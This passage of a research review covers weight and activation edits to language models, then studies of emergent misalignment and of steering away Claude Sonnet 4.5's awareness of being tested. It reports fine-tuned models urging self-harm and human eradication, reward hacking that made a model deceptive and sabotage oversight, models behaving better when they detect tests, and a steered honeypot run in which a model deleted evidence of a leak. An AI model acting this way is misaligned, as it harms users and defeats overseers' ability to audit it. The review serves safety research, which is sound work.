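The best edits for refusals and truthfulness changed a small number of attention heads, while the best edits for shorter reasoning changed many neurons across many layers. The best settings reflect this difference. They were around ρ = 0.2 and α = 0.8 for the heads that affect refusals in Llama-2-7B-Chat, and around ρ = 0.7 and α = 0.1 for the neurons that affect the length of Qwen3-4B's reasoning. With the refusal settings, a score of 0.2 gives a strength of 1 and a score of 0.1 gives 0. With the reasoning settings, the same scores give strengths of about 0.21 and 0.05.

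Sun and colleagues first tried the same coarse grid of settings for every behaviour, so the search could have chosen many weak edits for refusals or a few strong ones for reasoning. In separate tests, they edited only heads or only neurons. Heads alone produced most of the gains in refusals and truthfulness, and neurons alone produced most of the reduction in reasoning length. In Gemma-2-2B, most truthfulness edits had negative strengths, which suggests that the model improved mainly because some heads stopped promoting false answers.

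For refusals, Steer2Edit's edits were mostly in later layers, whereas Expected Safety Impact identifies mainly the middle layers of dense models. The results can differ because Steer2Edit selects only components that write along v.

The researchers ran five separate tests to see which parts of Steer2Edit matter, changing its input direction, scores and edit strengths. In one, they edited the same number of top-scoring components but without the gradual strengths of soft thresholding. This should select the same components, yet Llama-2-7B-Chat refused only 41% of the attacks, fewer than the unedited model. So the strength of the edits can matter as much as the choice of components. For OpenMath-Nemotron-7B, however, this version did slightly better than the full method.

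When the researchers removed the penalty that sets the edit strength to zero for components with weak scores, almost every component received an edit and Llama-2-7B-Chat no longer refused any request. They held the other settings constant, so the resulting edit may have been too strong. None of the five tests compared the selected heads and neurons with randomly chosen ones, so they do not show whether the selection mattered.

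Steer2Edit reached 88.2% refusals in Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 70.5% and 77.2% for two steering methods that select individual heads or activations, at roughly the same loss of accuracy. Sun and colleagues point out that each method chooses its own components, so this comparison also leaves open whether the difference comes from the selection or from the kind of edit.

### Training at the point where a solution goes wrong

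Steer2Edit calculates its edits without training. In *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025) instead train selected components on the places where a model's reasoning goes wrong. A model that gets a mathematics problem wrong can often solve it on another attempt. For each problem, the researchers collect a correct and an incorrect solution, one generated by always choosing the most likely token and the other by sampling. They then look for the pivotal token, whose choice determines whether the final answer is right.

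The first token that differs between a correct and an incorrect solution is often not the pivotal one. In one problem, Gemma-2-9B calculates that a year group of 67 pupils has 38 girls and 29 boys, and that 6 girls were absent. The two solutions first differ in punctuation, which does not affect the answer. The pivotal difference comes later, after "6 girls were absent, but", where the correct solution continues with "the" and the incorrect one with "no".

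To find such a token, the researchers give the model the beginning of the sampled solution and let it finish by always choosing the most likely next token. They repeat this, adding the next token of the sampled solution each time, until the final answer changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The last token they added is the pivotal token. This takes many runs, but it tests each token's effect directly.

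The researchers next look for components that favour the better token. They give every neuron, and the query, key and value parts of every attention head, a setting m between 0 and 1, which multiplies the component's output by 1 + m. Gradient descent adjusts the settings to increase the better token's logit relative to the worse one's, with a penalty on the sum of the settings. This selects components that help when their output doubles. The researchers then train only those components' weights for 50 steps, again to widen the gap between the two logits.

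The method was tested on GSM-Symbolic, which generates school mathematics problems by filling in 100 templates with different details. The table gives accuracy gains in percentage points. The LoRA adapters were trained on a larger set of ordinary examples.

| Model | Original accuracy | Gain, selected components | Share selected | Gain, all components | Gain, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.7% | 7.4 | 0.17% | 6.8 | 4.3 |
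| Gemma-2-2B | 41.1% | 11.4 | 1.59% | 12.1 | 16.8 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 74.2% | 4.4 | 0.44% | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.9% | 5.5 | 0.25% | 6.7 | 0.7 |

The paper's abstract reports gains of up to 11.4% while changing "as little as 1.59%" of components. Both figures come from Gemma-2-2B, and 1.59% is the largest share in the experiment, not the smallest. These shares count a neuron and a part of an attention head equally, although the head part has far more weights. The method selected about 180 of Gemma-2-2B's 208 query heads, so the edit reached most of the model's attention. The selected query, key and value parts contain about 186 million weights, or roughly 7% of the model.

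Training all components, the control for the selection step, worked just as well as training only the selected ones. Prakash and colleagues compared the two approaches in four models, using either the pivotal token or the first differing token. Training all components gave the larger gain in five of the eight comparisons, and most of the differences were small. The choice of token mattered more, and the pivotal token gave a larger gain than the first differing token in every comparison. For the selected components in Gemma-2-2B, it raised the gain from 2.9 to 11.4 points. The study did not include a control with randomly selected components.

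The comparison with LoRA is less informative because LoRA was trained on different data and its results depended heavily on the learning rate. In Gemma-2-9B, LoRA made the model worse at the problems at five of the eight learning rates. The published result uses the learning rate that scored best on the test set, which favours LoRA.

Training only selected components did little to limit side effects when the training used the pivotal token. Scores on general knowledge, trivia and truthfulness changed by −0.6 to +2.0 points whether the researchers trained selected components or all of them. But when training used the first differing token, Gemma-2-9B's trivia score fell by 0.4 points with selected components, compared with 4.0 points with all components.

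The gain in mathematics may be narrow, because the training and test problems came from the same 100 templates. A model could improve by learning to handle those templates. The model's scores on general science and mathematics questions rose by at most 0.8 points.

### Chosen components compared with others

*LOFIT* (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024) tested whether the choice of attention heads matters by making the same kind of edit to selected heads and to others. The method first trains scaling factors for the outputs of all heads and selects the 3% of heads whose factors become largest. It then discards the factors and trains a vector to add to each selected head's output. In Llama-2-7B, the vectors for the 32 selected heads contain 4,096 numbers in total.

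The researchers used three tasks: choosing truthful answers (TruthfulQA), reasoning from an altered fact (MQuAKE) and working out family relationships (CLUTRR). They then trained vectors for one task at heads selected for another. The table shows accuracy on TruthfulQA.

| Model | No training | Heads chosen for TruthfulQA | Heads chosen for MQuAKE | Heads chosen for CLUTRR | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
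| Gemma-7B | 31.5% | 60.5% | 54.7% | 55.2% | 55.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 28.4% | 58.1% | 45.8% | 47.1% | 46.6% |
| Llama-2-13B | 29.1% | 56.7% | 49.0% | 51.2% | 54.3% |

On TruthfulQA, the heads chosen for that task did best in every model, by up to 12 points. Heads chosen for other tasks did no better than random heads, and in Llama-2-13B they did worse. So the method does not simply find heads that are easy to train for any purpose. Heads chosen for MQuAKE also did best on that task, but the choice of heads hardly mattered for CLUTRR, where random heads in Llama-2-13B scored 90.7% and the selected heads scored 89.7%.

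However, most of the improvement did not depend on which heads were selected. Averaged over the three models and tasks, accuracy was about 38.5% without training, 69.4% with random heads and 73.4% with selected heads. Random heads gave nearly nine-tenths of the gain. Wang and Veitch's experiments on truthfulness gave a similar result.

Small edits of this kind can still have fewer side effects than LoRA. When Yin and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on TruthfulQA by modifying only 10% of its heads, its accuracy on trivia questions changed from 76.5% to 76.7%. Training with LoRA lowered it to 73.5%. This comparison does not show how much of the difference came from selecting heads, because LoRA also trained several hundred times as many parameters.

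The evidence for neurons depends on the test. In *Model Surgery*, published at NAACL 2025, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) reduced toxic language in Llama-2-7B. They trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic text from the model's activations, which gave them a direction for toxicity. They then selected the 16,384 of the model's 352,256 neurons whose gates (the weights that control how strongly a neuron switches on) pointed most nearly the opposite way. These neurons are normally inactive on toxic text. Adding the toxicity direction to their gates makes them switch on for such text and push the model away from toxicity.

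The researchers repeated the edit with random neurons, and then with a random direction. Lower scores mean less toxic text.

| Edit | RealToxicityPrompts | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4% | 79.1% |
| Toxicity direction, selected neurons | 5.2% | 39.9% |
| Toxicity direction, random neurons | 15.0% | 74.5% |
| Random direction, selected neurons | 41.2% | 76.9% |

On RealToxicityPrompts, random neurons gave 79% of the reduction that selected neurons gave, but on ToxiGen they gave only 12%. Judging by the first test alone, the direction would seem to matter much more than the choice of neurons. The side effects were similar, with average accuracy on general tasks falling from 35.9% to 34.9% for selected neurons and 34.7% for random ones.

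### Training the smallest weights

*GaLLoP* selects individual weights instead of heads or neurons. In this method, Choudhary, Sulaiman and colleagues (2025), in *GaLLoP*, rank weights by

score = |gradient| / |weight|

GaLLoP scores each weight by dividing the size of its gradient by the size of the weight, with a tiny constant added to the denominator so that it is never zero. A large gradient suggests that changing the weight will help with the new task, and GaLLoP treats a small weight as a sign that the model relies on it less. SNIP multiplies the same two quantities because it predicts the effect of removing a weight. If two weights have a gradient of 0.1 and sizes of 0.01 and 1, SNIP gives them scores of 0.001 and 0.1, while GaLLoP gives them 10 and 0.1, so the two methods rank them in opposite orders.

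The researchers first tested the effect of weight size alone by training Gemma-2B on one of eight reasoning tasks at a time and changing only the largest or only the smallest weights. Accuracy stayed at 3–4% when they changed the largest weights, no better than without training, but reached about 50–70% on the training task and 30–40% on the others when they changed the smallest.

This fits the failure of training super weights alone, where most of the trained weights were probably just very large. But Gemma-2B had almost no accuracy to lose, so its result cannot show whether training large weights does damage or has no effect. Rounding could contribute if the runs stored the weights in the 16-bit format used for training. Neighbouring values in this format are about 0.004 apart near 0.5 but only about 0.000008 apart near 0.001. An update of 0.00001 therefore changes a weight near 0.001 but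 is lost to rounding near 0.5.

In the main experiments, GaLLoP trained between 0.24% and 2.86% of weights. It beat SAFT, a method that selects weights by gradient alone, by about 10 points on average, both on the training task and on other tasks. In Llama-3-8B, it also beat LoRA, and its average accuracy on the other tasks stayed at or above the original model's. In Gemma-2B, LoRA was sometimes more accurate, and GaLLoP's perfect score for avoiding forgetting means little because the original model's accuracy was close to zero.

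These comparisons support choosing small weights over large ones, but Choudhary and colleagues did not include random weights in their main comparisons. Random weights are a demanding control because most weights in a model are small, so a random selection would also consist mostly of small weights. In Qi and colleagues' tests on mathematics, training a random tenth of the weights worked as well as training the selected tenth.

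### Improving a task by removing heads

Removing components alone sometimes improves a model's performance on a task. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, tested this in three models with about 3 billion parameters. They removed attention heads one at a time and selected the ten whose removal helped most on a set of sample questions. They then tried removing each of the 175 possible groups of one to three of these heads, and tested the best group on new questions.

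Accuracy rose for all 12 combinations of model and task, by 1.3 to 13.1 points. The largest gain was SmolLM3's in arithmetic, from 70.4% to 83.5%. Most of the other gains were much smaller. On a programming test, for instance, SmolLM3 gained 1.6 points, or eight of 500 problems.

Nguyen and colleagues show mathematically how training on two conflicting tasks can produce a head that makes a model worse. Suppose a model trains equally on tasks A and B, and both include an input U that is either 1 or −1. The right answer does not depend on U in task A, but includes 2U in task B. If the model multiplies U by β in both tasks, the squared error due to U is β² on task A and (2 − β)² on task B. The average error is smallest at β = 1, where the error is 1 on each task.

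In their simplified attention model, training from small random weights concentrates the use of U in one head, which is part of the best compromise between the two tasks. Removing that head sets β to 0, which lowers the error on task A from 1 to 0 but raises the error on task B from 1 to 4. The researchers do not claim that this explains their results in real language models. If it does, the heads whose removal improves arithmetic should be useful for something else, and testing only arithmetic would not reveal what got worse.

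Testing on new questions does not show how the selected heads compare with similar ones, but *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) makes this comparison for a group of heads that copy names. It uses 200 control groups of the same size, drawn from other heads in the same layers with similar measurable properties. In a model with 160 million parameters, intervening on the selected heads had an effect of 1.092 on the main measure, while the control groups' effects ranged from −0.023 to 0.056. In another comparison, the selected group ranked only at the 99th percentile, so a few control groups did at least as well.

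## A rank-1 adapter that makes a model broadly misaligned

Fine-tuning can unintentionally change a model's behaviour. If developers train a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, it may start giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to medicine. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, after training OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with undisclosed security flaws. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the model then told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity. When Betley and colleagues presented the same kind of code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared, so the flawed code alone does not explain it.

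To measure emergent misalignment, researchers usually have another language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish from a damaged model. The share of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the original study found a rate of 20% on eight questions chosen after the fact, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

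### Stronger effects in smaller models

The clearest open-model example in the original study was a version of Qwen-Coder-32B trained on insecure code. It gave misaligned answers only 6% of the time and incoherent ones 33% of the time. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) instead trained models on harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. These models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and 99% of their answers were coherent.

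The effect appeared in all nine Qwen, Gemma and Llama models tested, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, though it was weaker in Gemma. The rate of misaligned answers reached 9% in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Most of these experiments used LoRA adapters, but training all the weights of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model also produced misaligned answers up to 36% of the time. The low rank of an adapter therefore does not cause the effect.

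Training on insecure code gives less consistent results. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that training a LoRA adapter on insecure code made Qwen2.5-32B broadly misaligned, but training all the weights on the same data did not. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, with two random seeds each, and compared them with versions trained on secure code. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned with both seeds. The results for harmful advice may therefore not apply to other kinds of harmful training data.

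### An adapter as a variable steering vector

Turner and colleagues then reduced the edit to a single rank-1 adapter on the down projection of one middle layer in Qwen2.5-14B. The model gave misaligned answers 9.5% of the time when they trained the adapter on sports advice, 16% on medical advice and 21.5% on financial advice. More than 99.5% of the answers were coherent.

Like the rank-1 edits in Steer2Edit, the adapter reads one direction, a, and writes another, b. If h holds the neurons' activations at one token, the output of the matrix W becomes

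Wh + (a · h)b

The down projection writes directly to the residual stream, so the adapter acts as a steering vector b whose strength, a · h, varies from token to token.

The vector a determines when the adapter acts, and b determines what it does. Training could in principle have found an a that activates the adapter only on medical questions, which would have confined the bad advice to medicine. But the model also gave misaligned answers to other questions, so a · h was not close to zero on those questions.

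### An abrupt turn during training

Turner and colleagues found that the adapter learned its direction within a narrow window of training steps. According to a summary in *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), the transition was visible both in the adapter's weights and in how misalignment responded to scaling. The summary also cites work in which behaviour changed well after the size of the gradient peaked.

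To find such a turn, researchers compare an adapter vector v at three points in training, for instance at step t, five steps earlier and five steps later. They compute the cosine of the angle between two differences:

cos(vₜ₋₅ − vₜ, vₜ₊₅ − vₜ)

If the vector moves in a straight line, the differences point in opposite directions and the cosine is −1. If it reverses direction, the cosine is 1. A right-angled turn gives a cosine of 0. For example, a vector that moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1) has differences of (−1, 0) and (0, 1).

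Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) looked for this signal in *An Emergent Mirage* while training the same Qwen model alternately on harmful and safe financial advice. They saw one sudden turn in the first phase, but it did not match the change in misaligned answers. Later phases had several peaks and troughs whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. This is evidence against using the turn as a warning sign, but the comparison is flawed because they measured the turn in a model with a single adapter, while the misalignment scores they cite come from a model with many.

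### One direction shared by several models

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for a common cause inside the misaligned models. They trained nine rank-1 adapters in Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical advice, which led to misaligned answers 11.25% of the time. At each layer, they averaged the residual stream over misaligned answers and subtracted its average over aligned ones. To remove the resulting direction r, scaled to length 1, from a vector x, they replaced x with

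x − (x · r)r

Removing each layer's own direction lowered the misalignment rate to 0%, and removing one layer's direction throughout the model lowered it to 1%. Removing the direction also lowered the rate from 20.2% to 4.5% in a model trained on sports advice with 336 larger adapters. Adding such a direction to the original chat model at a middle layer produced misaligned answers up to 50% of the time.

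Of the nine adapters, two seemed to specialise in bad medical advice and six in misalignment on other subjects, so training had taught the model some narrow behaviour as well as general misalignment.

All these models started from the same chat model, which may already have contained the direction. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested this idea in Qwen2.5-14B. Before any harmful training, Nadaf gave the model identical responses, preceded by a description of the speaker as either reckless or cautious, and extracted a few directions from the differences in its activations. Removing these directions throughout later training on harmful advice lowered the misalignment rate from 27.7% to 0%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 27.5%.

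This suggests that harmful training draws on something the model has already learned, but the intervention also stopped the model from learning the bad advice. Nadaf therefore could not tell whether the intervention had removed a tendency towards misalignment or the ability to portray a bad character at all. Removing the directions only when running the trained model eliminated just 36% of the misalignment.

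The shared direction also depends on the kind of training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared directions from versions of Olmo-3.1-32B trained on different data. The average cosine similarity was 0.77 between the directions from bad medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its misalignment rate from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%. The rise could be a general effect of disturbing the model, because the comparison did not include removing a random direction. The results still show that a direction can work across several kinds of bad advice without being a universal direction for misalignment.

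### Two directions with similar effects

The cosine similarity between b and the misalignment direction found in the activations was only 0.04, even though a single rank-1 adapter adds only multiples of b. In this model's 5,120-dimensional space, the cosine similarity between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√5,120, or 0.014. The two vectors are therefore almost at right angles, though slightly more alike than random vectors usually are.

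Soligo and colleagues considered two explanations. One is that both vectors contain the direction that matters, mixed with a lot of unrelated material. Nadaf reports that removing the activation direction from b lowered the single-adapter model's misalignment rate from 17% to 13%. The cosine between b and this direction is 0.04, so the edit removes only 0.04², or 0.16%, of b's squared length. That small part seems to matter far more than its size suggests, but most of the effect remained without it. Removing the direction from the residual stream at the same layer lowered the rate to 4%, and removing it at every layer lowered it to 0.25%.

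The other explanation is that later layers turn different inputs into similar results. When the researchers added each vector separately to the original model, the resulting changes in later layers reached a cosine similarity of 0.42. So the adapter could write one direction, which later layers turn into another that influences the answers. This would explain why removing the second direction from the activations works so much better than removing it from the adapter's weights.

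### Why the general behaviour is easier to learn

A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, a paper at the ICLR 2026 conference, showed that a model can learn this narrow behaviour if training includes a penalty based on KL divergence. The penalty discourages changes to the model's predictions outside the training subject. Without it, the general behaviour wins, and the researchers found three differences that help explain why:

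- The general solution achieves a lower loss.
- It withstands small disturbances better.
- It has more influence on the model's predictions for the kind of text used in pre-training, which suggests that the model already had a use for it.

To see how the first difference could matter, suppose moving the weights one unit in the general direction lowers the training loss by 0.3, while one unit in the narrow direction lowers it by 0.1. Gradient descent moves in proportion to these slopes, so its first step goes three times as far in the general direction, even though either direction would teach the model the task. The penalty grows as the model's other behaviour changes, so it eventually stops movement in the general direction, and the rest of the learning happens in the narrow direction.

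In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule for one model trained on risky financial advice, looking for runs that learned the task equally well with less broad misalignment. They found none in which misalignment was meaningfully lower. This fits the explanation, although the schedules may have been too similar to lead to different solutions.

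Schreiber and Goldstein seem to have found the opposite. In the seven runs where insecure code caused misalignment, the models had learned 75–100% of the coding task (93% on average) before the misalignment became detectable. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment stayed near zero until step 8 of 40 and then rose sharply. Stopping training early may therefore avoid most of the misalignment, at least for code.

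However, Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as safe if it was not significantly more misaligned than one trained on secure code, so they could have missed a small shift. Nadaf found that even the first training update on insecure code made misaligned answers to unrelated questions relatively more likely, slightly more so than an update on the same code presented as educational material. But an update on ordinary chat data had an even stronger effect, so most of this early shift is not specific to harmful data.

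### Repairing a model by replacing heads

In August 2026, a researcher published a search for a small set of components that could repair a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on bad medical advice. The search covered all 784 attention heads and 224 groups of 2,368 neurons each, for a total of 1,008 units. Each test ran the original and the fine-tuned model on the same text and replaced a unit's activations in the fine-tuned model with those from the original.

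The search first selected the 200 units that fine-tuning had changed most. It tested each separately on multiple-choice medical questions and kept those that clearly favoured safe answers. It then added units one at a time, keeping each only if the whole set improved and a score on general science questions did not fall too far. The final set contained 17 attention heads in layers 12 to 19 and no groups of neurons.

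The researcher compared this repair with other methods on 36 new medical questions. A judge model rated the written answers, which were not labelled by method.

| Version of the model | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned, no repair | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| 17 heads replaced | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Three safe example answers in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| One direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
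| Instruction to be safe | 10 | 3 | 23 |

Replacing the 17 heads worked almost as well as going back to the original model, and accuracy on the science questions stayed at 100%. On the multiple-choice questions, the selected units moved the answers 8.0 logits towards safety, compared with 1.5 for 17 random units. But they also raised the model's margin on the science questions by 4.3 logits, compared with 0.2 for the random units, so the effect was not limited to medical questions. The written answers had no random control.

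The units that fine-tuning changed most were not the ones that affected behaviour most (rank correlation −0.17). According to the researcher, the adapter acted on feed-forward blocks, yet the search selected only attention heads. The heads may therefore carry a signal that other components create, as in the comparison of activation and weight patching earlier in this report.

The method also worked in Llama-3.1-8B after the researcher relaxed the limit on science scores. Safe answers rose from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the original model. Both tests used one random seed and measured only medical advice, the subject of the harmful training, so they do not show whether replacing the heads removes misalignment on other subjects. The repair also requires running two models at once.

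Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, tested this on questions outside the training subject. They made three misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-3B. In each version, they selected the five heads that moved the residual stream most towards that version's misalignment direction, and replaced those heads' outputs with the original model's. They repeated the test with ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

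| Training data | No repair | Selected heads replaced | Random heads replaced (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |

The selected heads reduced misaligned answers more than any of the random sets did, and coherence did not fall. This is good evidence that the choice of heads mattered, although the test used only nine prompts with 16 answers each. The same three heads were among the five selected in every version. With 368 candidates, three random selections would almost never all share even one head. However, all three searches used the same pairs of answers, written by the medical version, which may have made the selections more alike.

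### Repair by further fine-tuning

Developers can also reduce misalignment by training the model on good examples, even if these differ in subject or task from the harmful ones. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, divided their data into three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarisation). They made models misaligned using harmful examples from one combination of subject and task, then retrained them on good examples from another. For most combinations, misalignment fell to nearly zero on a broad set of questions.

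Very fast repairs can be misleading. Rao and colleagues at first found that 40 safe examples were enough to realign a model, which then resisted further harmful training. But the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones, and after the researchers matched the lengths, harmful training could misalign the model again.

Repaired models can also remain misaligned in situations that resemble the original training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes GPT-4o models trained first on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless behaviour. The second round of training greatly reduced misalignment in standard tests, but the models still sometimes gave misaligned answers when the prompt included instructions for a coding assistant. Askin and colleagues measured their near-zero rates in tests without such triggers, so those rates may overstate how complete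 the repairs were.

Editing the weights directly has been less successful. Nadaf tried three ways of removing the reckless-speaker directions from a model's weights after training, and none removed the misalignment. All three used the same method to translate activation directions into weight changes, so a different method might work.

### How broad the misalignment is

When Turner and colleagues announced their results, one commenter argued that "broadly misaligned" was an overstatement. The original study had trained models on insecure code, which is far removed from test questions about topics like relationships, and had found only weak misalignment when it used questions fixed in advance. The new datasets had much stronger effects, but their training examples were closer to the test questions, since both consisted of people asking for open-ended advice in plain English. On this view,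 the results showed how hard it is for misalignment to spread from one domain to another.

The researchers replied that the disagreement was mainly about definitions. They used "domain" to mean subject matter, and they considered recommending the wrong vitamin very different from advising someone to start a pyramid scheme or murder their husband. They had also found that 90% of the sports model's misaligned answers were not about sport. They cited a clearer case of crossing domains from OpenAI, which found that training a model to exploit flaws in how its tasks are scored also made it more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

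Later experiments support part of the objection. Askin and colleagues found that misalignment spread easily between subjects but less easily between tasks. A model trained to give harmful tutoring in medicine, for example, would be more likely to give harmful tutoring in finance than to write harmful summaries about medicine. Li and colleagues rewrote training data from advice into code, or from code into advice, without changing the content. This lowered the misalignment rate by an average of 52.5%.

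Li and colleagues also used the original model's activations to measure how far each test prompt was from the training prompts. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be less harmful on more distant prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. That figure overstates how well distance predicts the harmfulness of a single answer, because the researchers averaged over groups of prompts and reported the layer with the strongest correlation. For the three advice datasets, closer prompts also tended to be more open-ended, which gives a model more room to answer harmfully.

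A single misalignment rate also doesn't show which behaviours have changed. Domingues and colleagues took eight open models trained on 13 datasets and tested them for eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and excessive agreement with the user. They excluded test questions about the subject of the training data and compared most of the models with versions trained on good answers to the same prompts. Models with nearly the same overall rate often differed greatly in which behaviours had become worse.

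## Steering a model's awareness that it is being tested

Before releasing a model, developers test how it behaves, for instance by giving it a chance to cover up its own misconduct. If the model detects that the situation is a test, it may behave better than it would in real use. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" to mean that a model carries information about being tested, not that it is conscious.

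A model's awareness of being tested is verbalised when it writes that it may be in a test, and unverbalised when this information appears only in its activations. Someone who reads only the output will miss unverbalised awareness. Fortune (2025) reported on this problem in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model, could not rule out that the model's low rates of deception were partly due to its awareness of the tests.

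Awareness of being tested can also make behaviour worse. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* points out that a model may comply more readily with harmful requests when nothing real seems to be at stake. An auditor therefore cannot assume that the true rate of misbehaviour is always higher than the measured one.

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* found that a simple classifier could use the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to distinguish test prompts from real ones. It also classified existing safety tests as tests. Researchers can try to suppress the signal that distinguishes the two and see whether the model behaves differently.

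### How the method works

1. Build a steering vector, v, from two texts that differ mainly in whether they describe a test, by subtracting the activations for the "real" text from those for the "test" text.
2. Run the test again, replacing each activation vector x with x − sv, where s is the strength.
3. Compare how often the model mentions a test, and how often it misbehaves, with and without steering.

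One of Anthropic's pairs is "The following is a fictional scenario." and "The following is a real scenario." Anthropic has also used features, which are directions that a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, finds in a model's activations. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

Steering subtracts a fixed amount along a direction, whereas the researchers in the previous section suppressed the misalignment direction by removing it. If an activation vector has a value of 3 along the test direction, removing the direction leaves 0, but subtracting 10 leaves −7. Steering can therefore push a model past neutral, into a state that might not occur in either a test or ordinary use.

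In recent tests, Anthropic has used a steering strength of 0.1, where 1 corresponds to the average length of the activation vectors in the model's middle layer. If that length is 100, steering subtracts a vector of length about 10 from an activation vector in that layer. If the two vectors are at right angles, this turns the activation vector by about 6 degrees. But Anthropic steers at every layer, and the residual stream carries each change forward, so the small changes can add up.

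### A model whose real behaviour was known

Auditors usually do not know how a model would behave if it failed to notice a test, so they cannot check whether steering gives the right answer. Hua and colleagues (2025) solved this problem in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* (ICLR 2026) by training a model to behave differently, but harmlessly, in tests. They trained it to add type hints to its Python code when it was being tested. Type hints are optional labels that show what kind of data a function expects.

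The researchers first trained the model on documents saying that it writes type hints in tests but not in deployment, and that it knows a certain cue always means it is being tested. They then used expert iteration, which means sampling many outputs, keeping those that show the desired behaviour and training the model on them. The resulting model wrote type hints more often in tests than in deployment.

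Steering made the model act as it did in deployment, even when the cue was present. Hua and colleagues had built the vector from the model before this training, so it could not simply encode the reverse of the behaviour the training added.

The type-hint experiment is good evidence that steering can reveal how a model behaves outside tests. However, the researchers had deliberately linked the model's use of type hints to recognising a test, and type hints have nothing to do with ethics. In a safety test, a vector that makes a scenario seem less fictional might also directly weaken the model's caution. The experiment could not detect such a side effect.

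### Claude Sonnet 4.5

A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model. For Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, researchers suppressed 14 vectors one at a time. Ten were features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream", and four came from pairs of prompts. The table shows the results of three tests.

| Test | Mentioned a test, no steering | Misaligned, no steering | Misaligned, with steering |
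|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 scenarios that invite misconduct) | over 80% | 0% | 0–9%, depending on the vector |
| Sabotage of research (50 scenarios) | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Suppressing any of the 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often on the honeypots. For most vectors, suppression led to misaligned actions in 1–5% of scenarios or in none, and the highest rate was 8–9%. Without any steering, the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage scenarios. So Sonnet 4.5 still appears to have improved on Sonnet 4, even if its awareness of being tested hid some misconduct.

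In one honeypot, the model plays an assistant that has shared a company's techniques with students and could delete the evidence without leaving a record. Without steering, it refused to delete anything and did not mention a test. When the researchers suppressed a vector that contrasts testing with conversation, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. Anthropic took this to suggest that unspoken awareness of the test may have contributed to the refusal. It also noted that steering might have impaired the model's reasoning, or made it take every available action without considering whether it was ethical.

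As a control, Anthropic steered along ten random features, using vectors of the same length as those for the ten chosen features. The random vectors reduced mentions of a test less than the chosen ones did and caused no misaligned actions, so a disturbance of this size does not always cause misconduct. But ten directions are a small sample. If one in ten unrelated directions could cause misconduct, a random sample of ten would include none of them 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The random features were also not a matched control for the four vectors from prompt pairs, whose lengths varied.

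Steering shows the effect of artificially changing a direction, which may differ from the direction's effect in ordinary runs. Anthropic therefore also examined 1,000 unsteered responses that an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 gave to the honeypots. It measured four features that had become more active on such scenarios during training. Among responses that did not mention a test, these features predicted misconduct better than chance, but only weakly.

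Steering affected the earlier version more than the final one, and sometimes raised the earlier version's rate of misconduct above Sonnet 4's. Anthropic concluded that awareness of being tested probably explains some, but not all, of the improvement during training. It added that this awareness need not involve strategic deception, because noticing a test might remind the model of its ethical principles.

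### Later Claude models

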